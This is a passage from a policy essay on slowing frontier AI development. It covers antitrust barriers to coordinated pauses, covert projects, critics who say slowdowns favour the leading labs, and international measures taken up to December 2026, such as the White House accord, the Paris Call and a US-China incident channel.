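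One commenter objected that governments have failed for years to agree on adequate treaties about nuclear weapons and climate change. Another thought the real disagreement was whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. If someone considers the two equally bad, racing makes sense only if it lowers the chance of authoritarian rule by more than it raises the chance of losing control.

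### Competition law, hidden projects and wasted time

Competition law can treat an agreement to slow down much like a cartel, because rivals would be agreeing to limit their output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of an antitrust investigation may deter American laboratories from cooperating on safety even when this is clearly beneficial. Lawfare's article calls a coordinated pause the sharpest form of this problem. Congress could avoid most of this problem by ordering every company to slow down, since the companies would then be obeying a law rather than making a private agreement. An exemption for safety agreements would be quicker to use, but it could help companies protect their profits.

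A hidden project would escape these rules. As methods improve, even a project with far less computing power than the leaders could match their present models within a year or two. But secret projects need chips, electricity and skilled staff, all of which leave traces, and any of the staff could report the work. A slowdown can work despite some cheating if the hidden projects stay well behind, but it fails if algorithms improve so much that a modest data centre is enough to build an unsafe AGI.

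Companies could also waste the time gained by slowing down. Amodei expects researchers to learn a great deal from existing models, but the benefit depends on how many of them move to safety work and what they find. Meanwhile, companies could keep buying chips and collecting ideas, then advance very quickly once the limits ended. Unlike a pause with a fixed end date, a gradual speed limit has no single date on which everyone rushes ahead. A pause with no end date also avoids the rush, but it is harder to maintain.

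### Who gains from setting the pace

Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but argues that every one of his proposals benefits Anthropic. The company was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It also wants the government to require the kinds of testing it already does. Karpf thinks the industry should not design its own regulation, and that existing authorities such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the rules more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm. Some scientists distrust the warnings too. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improvement.

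A shared slowdown can favour whoever is ahead. If everyone moves at half speed, a follower that was three months behind the leader's current model now needs six months to reach it. This gives the leader more time to sell a product nobody else can match, and makes it take longer for newcomers to overtake the leader.

However, a self-interested plan can still make people safer. The July statement was also signed by people from companies that were behind, which would not obviously gain from freezing the current ranking. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work outside the companies, concludes that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support. Lawmakers could test the leaders' sincerity by adding rules that go against their interests, such as stricter limits on the most capable models or stronger liability. Amodei wants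 to keep existing liability law, under which companies answer for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, so a stricter liability rule would be a better test. Another test is whether the companies' lobbying matches their public statements. The New York legislator Alex Bores, whom Curi and colleagues quote, pointed out that technology companies have often said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

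### What governments had done by December 2026

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions possible future laws, but it is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

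A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, the two governments could use the channel to avoid mistaking this for an attack. In November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent had announced the start of the talks. Neither country has agreed to slow down or to let the other inspect its laboratories, but they would need a channel like this before they could agree on anything stronger.

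The Paris Call of 9 November deals more directly with losing control of AI. The leaders of nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, signed it along with nine companies, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The next day, Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) counted six countries and ten companies. The developers promised to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The signatories also agreed to work on common evaluation methods and to share warnings about serious incidents.

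The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although Bessent took part in the discussions. Without them, the signatories could not slow frontier AI development even if they wanted to. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A conditional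 promise between countries needs that kind of verification. But Guterres can't require anyone to provide it, and a year is long compared with the six to twelve months in which Amodei feared a group of agents might become able to take over the internet.

None of these four measures legally requires a company or a country to slow down. California, New York and the European Union have binding laws on advanced AI, but those laws govern how companies manage and report risks and don't limit the pace of development. American export controls on chips are also binding, but the US government intends them to slow AI development only in China.
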